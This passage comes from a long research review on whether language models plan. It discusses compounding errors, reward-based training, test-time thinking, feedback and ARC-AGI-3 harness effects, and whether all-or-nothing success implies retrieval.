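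Reduced effort is therefore a plausible cause in *RELIC* and in the Tower of Hanoi, where reasoning traces also got shorter near the point of collapse. It doesn't fit Gemini 3 Pro's failures in Blocksworld, which were most common where its reasoning was longest.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make more mistakes after seeing their own. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "drive" is 12 and "alone" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 to −18. The task requires no planning, because the prompts supply every step.

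Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when answering without writing out any working, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall reflects new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

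The conversation also gets longer with every turn, which could cause mistakes. To separate the effect of length from that of the model's earlier errors, the researchers replaced its earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Length affected larger models less, and the largest were almost perfect after 100 error-free turns, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

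When Qwen3 models had their reasoning mode switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that the models ignored the old answers, since their reasoning traces did not refer back to them. Reasoning also allowed models to carry out many more steps in one response. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

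The experiment does not rule out self-conditioning within a single long reasoning trace, because the Qwen3 models' context included their earlier answers but not their earlier traces. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) examines models that get stuck repeating themselves within a trace, and attributes this partly to imperfect learning, which leads a model to make similar errors at successive points. A loop can start without accumulated mistakes, but they can make one more likely. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens reduces looping but does not correct the underlying errors.

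Some mistakes persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, process a long series of records and number each one. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one of the model's earlier numbers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected itself. When each new record came with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

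If one illegal move fails a plan, self-conditioning lowers the success rate only when the model could otherwise have recovered from its first mistake, for example by correcting its working before giving an answer. Without recovery, the plan has already failed by the time the first mistake can cause a second. Suppose a model that doesn't correct its mistakes has a 1% chance of error on each of 100 moves until it makes one. It will produce a perfect plan 37% of the time, whether its error rate after that first mistake stays at 1% or jumps to 50%. Self-conditioning can still make failed plans much worse, which would help explain why some of them get so little partial credit.

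Agents often have that chance, because many of their mistakes are reversible. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs, including runs by Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong when the previous step was correct, compared with 40.4% when it was wrong. In general computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

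Even differences this large would not be enough to make mistakes keep building up over a run. If the chance of a mistake depended only on the previous step, mistakes would come in clusters averaging about two steps, and roughly 5% of steps in software engineering and 11% in computer use would be wrong. Part of the difference may come from pooling easy and hard tasks, because an agent on a task that is too hard for it will make many mistakes in a row even if none of them causes the next.

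Agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests and error messages expose many mistakes, and 19% in computer use. In about 43% of the failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single mistake that marked the turning point.

### One weak ability

A model could also fail suddenly when problems start to require something it is bad at, however good it is at everything else. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for evidence of this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each answer as the result of a test-taker's ability, θ, and a question's difficulty, *b*. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − *b*), where

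σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability exceeds difficulty and 0% as it falls short.

The researchers gave eleven open-weight models 1,040 questions about planning problems, of eight kinds. Some ask which actions are legal now or what an action would change, while others ask what could ever become true or what every successful plan has to achieve along the way. The researchers then compared several ways in which abilities might combine. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from two abilities whose probabilities multiply:

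P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂).

They interpret the first ability as reasoning about individual actions and their immediate effects, and the second as working out which situations can be reached at all.

Questions about which actions can ever become legal have an average difficulty of 3.63 on the second ability. For a model whose second ability is 0, the second factor is σ(−3.63), or about 0.026. The first factor can't exceed 1, so the model's chance of success can't exceed 2.6%, however high its first ability. The models' average accuracy on these questions was 2.9%. If the abilities could compensate for each other, the formula would be σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − *d*), with a single difficulty *d*. With *d* at 3.63, a model with a first ability of 6 and a second ability of 0 would succeed 91% of the time.

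Larger models scored much higher on the first ability but hardly any higher on the second, which written reasoning did not improve either. This could explain why a model that tracks every action correctly still fails whenever a problem requires a broader view.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the formula may suggest. The two-ability product predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for a single ability. The models tested had at most 27 billion parameters, and leading commercial systems may not have the same weakness.

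Huang and colleagues also tested their interpretation by giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of what could be reached. Its accuracy on questions about which facts can become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce such a list itself, its accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because it translated the problem into code incorrectly. On the hardest questions, about which actions can become legal, the complete list raised accuracy only from 6.9% to 10.0%. The list should have helped far more if the models' main weakness were working out what can be reached.

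The question format also affected accuracy. On the same hardest kind of question, models that reasoned before answering got 69% right when choosing from four options, but only about 3% when they had to produce the answer themselves. They evidently had some relevant ability that the open-ended questions did not reveal.

Even if the product formula is right, it does not by itself make success collapse suddenly. Difficulty has to rise by 4.4 units for either factor to fall from 90% to 10%, so if difficulty rises gradually as puzzles grow, success also falls gradually. A sudden collapse requires a small change in a puzzle to make it much harder, as when a routine that worked for smaller versions stops working. Longer plans don't seem to have this effect. In this study, questions about problems with longer plans were slightly easier on the second ability (correlation −0.28) and only marginally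 harder on the first.

### Training that rewards only complete success

Rewarding a model for answers that pass a program's check is a form of reinforcement learning. In a common version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If successes earn 1, failures earn 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the successful ones and less likely to produce answers like the failed ones.

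If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same is true if all 16 succeed. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *N* attempts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
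| 0.01% | 0.16% |

When a model solves a problem 10% of the time, it soon has successes to learn from, and each improvement makes further successes more likely. At 0.01%, only about one group of attempts in 600 is useful for training. Training could therefore turn a moderate difference in difficulty into a large difference in success.

Long plans make this cut-off sharper. With 99% reliability per step, a model completes a 100-step plan 37% of the time, a 500-step plan 0.7% of the time and a 1,000-step plan 0.004% of the time. A group of 16 attempts would almost always include a success at 100 steps, but would include one only about 10% of the time at 500 steps and 0.07% of the time at 1,000 steps. Whether the model can still learn to solve long problems depends on how well its improvements on shorter ones carry over. If practice on 100-step plans makes every step more reliable, the model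 will also complete 1,000-step plans more often.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied the process in very small models trained on text games. In one example, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only a hammer will work. The best policy in the basic version is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer. The study used nine such rules, each with its own obstacle and tools, and the researchers controlled how often the initial training text showed a player switching in time.

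When timely switches were rare, a model trained with reinforcement learning nearly always learned all of the rules or none. Across 210 training runs, the model learned no rules in 138, all nine in 53, and some of them in 19. The best predictor of success was the number of groups expected to contain a successful switch. The chance of success rose gradually with that number, from one run in ten with about 10 such groups to about half with 35 and nine in ten with 80.

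The successful runs had learned something general. In one, the model never tried the hammer for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. In the unsuccessful runs with the rarest switches, training reduced the small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. But at one level of rarity where no run had succeeded, 15 of 20 succeeded when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave them four or eight times as much training.

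Results from a larger model also suggest that success rates move towards the extremes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with eight attempts each. The share of problems that it solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. On a separate set of 500 problems, GRPO raised the model's average success rate from 64.5% to 77.5%, but the share that it never solved in 256 attempts also rose, from 3.8% to 7.0%. The average success rate among problems that it solved at least once therefore rose from about 67% to 83%.

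Reinforcement learning also made some problems solvable early in training that the model had failed in all 256 attempts, although the model lost more problems than it gained as training went on. Chen and colleagues then used a different rule that also learns from groups of attempts that all fail, by making their wrong answers less likely. When they trained only on problems with no successes, the share of difficult problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts rose above its original level. The failure to learn from such groups thus comes from the usual way of comparing attempts, which developers can change.

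*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they were trained from. Most of the improvement came from finishing more answers within the token limit and getting a larger share of the finished answers right. Problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Training mostly made these models better at problems they could already solve some of the time.

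Yang's results also suggest a link between this kind of training and reduced effort. An unfinished answer earns no reward, however good it is, so training with a tight token limit teaches a model to write less, whereas models trained with a generous limit learned to write more. Training could therefore partly explain why models tend to stop early on long puzzles, though Yang did not test this.

*AuXSpec* (2026) found a much larger expansion in the set of problems solved by a model that writes formal descriptions of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, up from 85.7%. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version had never solved, and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved. Fewer problems had a success rate near zero, so pass-or-fail training does not always make hard problems less likely to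 be solved.

In theory, training with a reliable checker should eventually raise success on every problem. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that, when the checker makes mistakes, the share of wrong answers to a problem still falls towards zero if the checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, but rises towards 100% if the reverse is true. With a good checker, any problems left near zero success would then be ones for which training had not yet produced enough correct attempts.

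The most direct test for planning would be to plot one model's success against plan length before and after training with pass-or-fail rewards. If these rewards cause abrupt failure, the curve should become steeper. If the curve shifts towards longer plans but keeps its shape, the model has become more reliable and something else causes any sharp drop.

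## Do models improve by degrees with more thinking, feedback or practice?

A model's average accuracy over many problems usually rises gradually as it is allowed to think for longer. On most individual problems, though, repeated attempts tend to be either all correct or all wrong. Scores also rise when a model gets feedback and tries again, but a second try can succeed by luck. Whether models improve with practice depends heavily on how much of their earlier work they can still see.

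### More thinking on one attempt

*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) measured how accuracy changes during a reasoning trace. Every 2,048 tokens, a program copied the unfinished trace of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and made the model answer immediately from the copy, while the original trace continued undisturbed. On 1,276 hard questions, about half of them in mathematics, accuracy rose steadily to 73% at 32,000 tokens and was still rising. Letting the 213 unfinished traces run to 80,000 tokens raised it to about 76%. On an easier set of questions, accuracy levelled off earlier.

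Experiments that cut reasoning traces short also find gradual changes. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models kept over 90% of their correct answers when they had only the first three quarters of their reasoning, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing 67% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6%.

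More thinking can also lower accuracy. *SubTokenTest* (2026) set fixed thinking budgets for tasks that depend on the individual characters within tokens. Accuracy rose as the budget grew to 512 tokens, stayed level from 1,024 to 2,048 and then fell. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall, in which long traces become unstable and repetitive.

Traces are harder to interpret when the model determined their length itself. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write more on harder problems, so long traces would be wrong more often even if length did no harm. Lorup controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same problem. When one attempt was right and another wrong, the shorter one was right 60% of the time.

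The clearest planning data come from an older paper. *The Illusion of Thinking* extracted the candidate solutions from models' reasoning traces and checked each one. In the Tower of Hanoi, longer thinking helped only with five to seven discs, where later candidates were slightly more accurate than earlier ones. With eight or more, accuracy was near zero throughout the trace. With four or fewer, accuracy declined as the trace went on, because the models often found the solution early and then considered wrong ones.

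### How single problems flip under a smooth average

An average over problems can hide sudden changes, just as an average over people can. Suppose one problem needs 1,000 tokens of thinking, another 2,000, and so on up to 32,000. Average accuracy then rises in a straight line as the model thinks longer, although each problem goes from never solved to always solved in one step. Distinguishing this from a gradual rise in the chance of solving each problem requires repeated attempts at the same problems.

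Within a single trace, correctness can only change in steps, because the answer it would give at any point is either right or wrong. In half of Lorup's traces, the answer stopped changing within the first 36% of the thinking, but it was not possible to tell this from the answers up to that point. Stopping as soon as three successive answers agreed lowered accuracy on the hard questions by 9.2 percentage points, because the model often abandoned an early answer for a better one. If separate attempts at a problem reach the right answer at different points, the success rate on that problem rises gradually even though each attempt changes suddenly.

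To settle this question, researchers would need many attempts at each problem at each of several thinking lengths. Lorup's data cover part of this. The model made three attempts at each hard question with up to 64,000 tokens, and about 75% of attempts succeeded. If every question had offered the same 75% chance, the three attempts would have been all right or all wrong on about 44% of the questions, but this happened on about 85%. At that length, the model's results on each question were close to all-or-nothing across repeated attempts, but the data don't show how quickly each question went from unsolved to solved as the thinking got longer.

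*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) uses far more attempts per problem, with 128 for each of the 30 questions in a 2025 mathematics competition. It compares ordinary reasoning traces with a method called Delethink, in which the model works in chunks and can continue for up to 128,000 tokens. With longer traces, the model reliably solved several questions that it had rarely solved with shorter ones, but not others. With 128 attempts, each success rate is accurate to within about 9 percentage points. But each question has only one average length and one success rate per method, so success could have risen suddenly or gradually with length, and some of the change may be due to the method instead.

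### Feedback or just another try?

Planning problems are well suited to feedback because a program can run a failed plan and report the error, for example that the gripper tried to pick up block A while block B was on top of it. If the next plan works, the model may have corrected its mistake or just been luckier.

Independent attempts are the baseline for judging whether feedback helps. If each attempt has a success rate of *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 30%, five attempts give an 83% chance of success. A model that reaches 83% by its fifth attempt with detailed error reports has therefore done no better than one that is told only "wrong, try again" and starts afresh each time.

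The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using the average success rate over a whole set can be badly misleading. In both sets below, 30% of first attempts succeed:

| Independent attempts | Every problem solved 30% of the time | Half solved 60% of the time, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |

Suppose that feedback brings the model to 70% after five attempts. On the first set, that is worse than five fresh attempts would do. On the second, the model solved at least 20% of the problems only because of the feedback, since fresh attempts could never have solved more than 50%. Researchers therefore have to run the independent attempts rather than calculate their success rate from an average.

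Lorup's results show how large the error can be. On a separate set of 498 problems, Qwen3.5-9B was right in 86.5% of attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 99.97% of them at least once in four attempts, but it solved 91.9%.

The same difficulty affects the sliding-puzzle experiment by Schepanowski and Ling, in which GPT-5-Thinking solved at most 30% of puzzles on the first attempt and 68% when it could resume up to three times with feedback. Four independent attempts would solve 76% of puzzles if each attempt had a 30% chance on every puzzle, but only 30% if the model always failed the same ones, so the 68% could reflect substantial repair or none. The later attempts also had advantages that a fresh attempt would lack, such as being given the length of the shortest solution.

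A better comparison could start from the published results of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems that includes Blocksworld. AIMS's *PlanBench*, a collection hosted at Stanford, covers 11,076 items and 42 test subjects. It contains full prompts, outputs and verdicts on whether each plan was valid, and some of the runs include feedback. Researchers could compare each run with feedback to as many independent attempts by the same model at the same problem as that run contains, and run more attempts where the collection has too few.

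Success with feedback on problems that the model never solves without it would be the strongest sign of repair. The revised plans would also be evidence, because a model that repairs a plan should keep the part that worked and change the faulty step, whereas a fresh guess may differ from the beginning. Feedback could also make a model do worse than a fresh start, because the failed plan stays in the conversation. Sinha and colleagues found that models that answer without written reasoning make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes.

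### Practice over successive problems

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of people with groups of models on a guessing game. Each player submits a number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate or see each other's numbers. After each round, they learn either whether the total was too high or too low (directional feedback) or exactly how far off it was (numerical feedback). A game ends after 15 rounds if the group hasn't hit the target. Groups of 2 to 17 players played ten games, five with each kind of feedback.

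Human groups got faster with practice, needing an average of 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game when feedback was directional, or about 3.6 fewer in the fifth game than in the first. With numerical feedback, they needed 0.57 fewer per game. The trend was downward in 78% of groups with directional feedback and 72% with numerical feedback. For models, the average change with directional feedback ranged from 0.39 fewer rounds per game to 0.31 more, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Most were also close to flat with numerical feedback, but groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasoned in writing needed 0.89 more rounds with each successive game.

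The models tended to overcorrect. If three players' total is 30 too high and each player subtracts 30, the new total is 60 too low. On average, human groups corrected 77% of an error and model groups 139%, so a total that was 30 too high would become about 7 too high for people and about 12 too low for models. In the largest groups, 19% of human players but no models kept the same number for a whole game, and the players who did so left fewer others to coordinate.

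These results may not hold for current models. The study used DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which date from 2024 and 2025, and the human data come from an experiment published in 2011. Some model groups also had little room to show improvement. Small groups of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus averaged 6.7 rounds with directional feedback, already better than the human average of 9.3. Several kinds of model group never solved a numerical game with four or more players. Every failure counted as 15 rounds, so these groups could have got closer to the target without any change in their results.

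Memory may also have mattered. When the models reasoned in writing, Maini and colleagues kept the models' past guesses but deleted the reasoning, so a model could not return to an earlier idea about the other players. The human groups clearly improved, but an average slope can't show whether a group improved gradually or suddenly found a good arrangement.

Models can learn the same material almost immediately or slowly, depending on whether they have it in their context or are trained on it. Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), taught people and three older open-weight models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. Learners saw true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking and found out the right answers. People took about ten repetitions to exceed 90% accuracy. Models that had the earlier statements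 and answers in their context needed no more than two. When the same models were trained on the statements instead, they needed 35, and their accuracy barely changed for a long stretch at the start.

Memorising the statements quickly or thoroughly did not guarantee understanding. The trained models scored 100% on the statements they had practised but fell to chance when the two names were swapped, for example when "Lincoln is better than Presley" became "Presley is worse than Lincoln". The people who had learned the statements scored 86–90% on a test that included such reversals and comparisons between names further apart in the ranking. Those who reported keeping the whole ranking in mind did best.

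### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a harder test of learning, a collection of small video games without instructions. The player sees a coloured grid, has a few possible actions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so practice on the first levels should help with the rest.

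The score measures how few actions a model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, *h* / *a*)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores nothing. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this scoring penalises unguided exploration heavily but does not penalise internal reasoning.

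The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The testers stopped a model once it had used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, and finishing a level at that limit still earns 4%. Opus 4.6 therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by their importance, so inefficiency alone can't explain its low score.

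Scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

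Later models also did much better with such a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results for the standard harness, in which a model can carry forward notes of its choice, and for an adapted one that preserves its reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
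| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More thinking raised the score on the standard harness by smaller and smaller amounts, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as typical. It made almost no difference on the adapted harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Scores so close to 100% leave little room for improvement, but the contrast also suggests that the model spent much of its extra thinking on the standard harness recovering what it had already worked out. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

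In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this result also required the adapted harness. With the standard harness, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

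These averages can also hide sudden changes in individual games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a specialised harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another, it scored 0% both ways. The foundation calls this "extreme bimodal performance" and takes it as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to new games. To find out whether a model learns a game gradually, researchers would have to measure its efficiency from level to level, over repeated runs that each start with no memory of earlier ones.

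## Does all-or-nothing success show that a solution was retrieved?

The argument from all-or-nothing success to retrieval has four premises:

1. Language models solve a planning problem perfectly or fail it completely.
2. Retrieval produces this pattern, because a stored solution is either there or missing.
3. Working a problem out doesn't produce it, because a solver who gets stuck has usually made some progress.
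4. A system that retrieves its solutions is not planning.

The argument's conclusion is that language models do not plan. Its premise that models either succeed perfectly or fail completely holds only for some models and puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro's plans in the Grand Challenge fit it, while Astra's wasteful sliding-puzzle plans do not. Even where this premise holds, the other three have problems.

### Why the argument is attractive

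Suppose two students take an exam on Blocksworld. One has memorised the solutions to a set of exercises, and the other has learned how the blocks move. The first writes perfect plans for the problems she recognises and nonsense for the rest. On harder problems, the second makes some unnecessary moves and leaves some towers unfinished. A teacher who finds perfect plans alongside nonsense will suspect memorising, and will usually be right. The teacher has more reason to suspect it if every correct plan is also the shortest possible, because textbook solutions tend not to waste moves.

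Kambhampati (2024) similarly argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that the job interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" may once have shown how well a candidate could reason, but now mostly shows who has practised such questions. A language model has trained on far more of this material than any candidate could read.

The teacher can draw this conclusion because she knows how students who understand a subject tend to fail. Millière and Rathkopf point out that psychological tests rely on many such background assumptions about people, and that we have no prior reason to think these assumptions hold for language models.

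### The approximate-retrieval position

Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, is the best-known defender of the view that models retrieve solutions. He compares a language model to a giant, unreliable memory. He calls what it does approximate retrieval, because the model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word instead of returning exactly what was stored, as a database does.

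Some of the early evidence came from Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023). In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, they tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 (34%). The researchers then compared the shortest-plan lengths of the solved problems with those of the whole set. They found that GPT-4's success did not follow this usual measure of difficulty, and concluded that easy and hard problems are the same to a language model, which only predicts the next token.

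This result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 was not a reasoning model and problems with at most five blocks don't vary much in difficulty. It also shows success that does not depend on plan length, whereas the binary curve in the argument above depends on length very strongly. A model that copied stored plans should succeed wherever its training text happened to contain the problem. This would explain a sudden drop at a particular length only if the training text covered shorter problems much better. That is plausible for puzzles with a handful of blocks, but much less plausible for the High Towers problems, which researchers generated for their study. Gemini solved some of the middle-length ones and none of the longest, but its training text is unlikely to have contained either group.

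The group relied more on the finding that GPT-4 solved almost none of the problems in obfuscated form. So the approximate-retrieval position can hold even if the argument from all-or-nothing success fails.

Kambhampati has since extended the position to reasoning models. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe training on program-checked answers as compiling the checker's signal into the model, which then guesses better without the checker. They speculate that the text a model writes before its answer helps by making the problem more like those in its training, whether or not that text is a logical derivation.

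In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati places reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He thinks they mostly don't learn the algorithm for a task. He uses "inference horizon" to mean the limit of a model's training and its ability to follow steps, and he thinks this limit caused the collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that those results were wrong. He blames a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

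Abrupt failure may reflect an inference horizon, a limit on how many steps a model can follow, rather than a missing answer. A model with such a limit will fail abruptly on problems that need more steps, even if it has stored no solutions.

### Retrieval can fail by degrees

On Kambhampati's own account, retrieval need not be all-or-nothing. He writes that models can't be relied on to memorise complete answers, because they mix and match as they rebuild them. A plan rebuilt this way can be mostly right.

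A harder version of the three-block problem from the start, with C on A and B beside them, has a fourth block, D, on top of C. The goal is still A on B on C. Given the similarity, a model that has memorised the six-action plan might reproduce it unchanged. That plan fails at the first action, because the gripper can't lift C while D is on it. The correct plan is to unstack D, put it down and then carry out the same six actions. The model has produced six of the eight actions in the right order, but a pass-or-fail test gives it zero.

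GPT-4's failed plans seem to have been partly right in this way. Valmeekam and colleagues, in Kambhampati's group, gave GPT-4's Blocksworld plans to LPG, a program that repairs a flawed plan step by step. LPG needed 8.9 steps on average, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. The 8.9 average appears to include the third of GPT-4's plans that were already correct. If those needed no steps, the others needed about 13.5, still fewer than from an empty plan. So the group found partial progress in a model that they believed was retrieving solutions.

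Familiarity can also affect success by degrees. van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. If a model relies on familiarity and longer problems are less familiar, its success could decline quite smoothly as problems get longer.

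### Working a problem out can fail all at once

A system can show all-or-nothing success without retrieving its answers. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds correctly until a total needs nine digits, and then shows an error. It never gives a partly correct answer, yet it computes each sum with a general method instead of looking it up.

A language model could fail for the same reason. If a model followed a correct method at Gemini 3 Pro's rate of about 47 tokens per action and could write only 30,000 tokens, it would solve every problem of up to 638 actions and no longer ones. Bohnet and colleagues explain Gemini's binary shift in roughly this way.

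They also assumed the opposite about retrieval, asking whether Gemini traces the structure of the towers or relies on approximate retrieval "that degrades with scale". On that assumption, plans that stay optimal until they fail are evidence against retrieval, while in the argument above the same plans are evidence for it. Bohnet and colleagues concede they can't rule out that Gemini repeatedly applies a simple pattern.

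Search can produce an even sharper drop from success to failure. Suppose a program examines sequences of moves in order of length, with three options at each step, and stops after a million sequences. There are about 797,000 sequences of up to 12 moves, so it solves every problem that can be solved within 12 moves. Another 1.6 million sequences have exactly 13 moves, and it reaches only about 13% of them before stopping, so its success rate falls from 100% at 12 moves to about 13% at 13 and zero at 14. Every plan it finds is optimal. The A* planner behaves like this by design. Both programs only search, so a binary profile can't show that a solver doesn't search.

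People's answers can also be close to all-or-nothing. Valmeekam and colleagues asked 50 people to solve one Blocksworld problem each. Thirty-five gave an optimal plan, four gave a valid but longer one, and eleven gave a plan with an illegal action. Nobody gave a legal plan that failed to reach the goal. In a second study, 10 of 49 people working without help failed, and all 10 gave illegal plans. Some of the illegal plans may have been nearly right, and giving each person one problem can't show how success changes with difficulty. But many of the results for models have the same limits, and few would conclude that these people had memorised their plans.

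### Is it biased to expect a human-like pattern?

Millière and Rathkopf describe two kinds of anthropocentric bias in research on language models. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability, when the failure may have another cause, such as a limit on how much the model can write. The second, "mechanistic chauvinism", is assuming that a model's way of solving a problem can't be general if it differs from the human way.

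The argument from all-or-nothing success is open to both charges. It relies on a collapse on large problems as evidence of how the model solved the small ones, and on a supposedly human pattern of failure as the sign of working something out. It may also be wrong about people, since more than a fifth of those in the study above failed a puzzle with at most five blocks. Millière cites the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence.

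Unequal test conditions can make such comparisons less reliable. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study in which people did better than language models at grammatical agreement in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

One reply is that human thinking is the right standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point, but not as a condition that every competent system must meet.

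Kambhampati and colleagues have a stronger reply, that their case does not depend on human-likeness. They ask whether the steps a model writes lead logically to its solution, which can be checked whether or not a person would have taken those steps. This answers the charge of bias, but it does not establish that all-or-nothing success shows retrieval, because that argument needs a claim about how genuine problem solvers fail.

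Millière and Rathkopf agree with the other side that a model with a huge table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle new ones. They care about how general the method is, so the next question is what a model retrieves.

### Retrieving an answer, a template or a method

If a model retrieves a complete answer, it has not planned on that occasion. This is the clearest case for the sceptic, but retrieving complete answers can't explain success on problems that nobody had solved before. Quanta Magazine recounts that in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. No training text contained the solution. Kambhampati does not dispute the achievement, and approximate retrieval allows for it, because a model could build a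 new proof by combining familiar kinds of steps.

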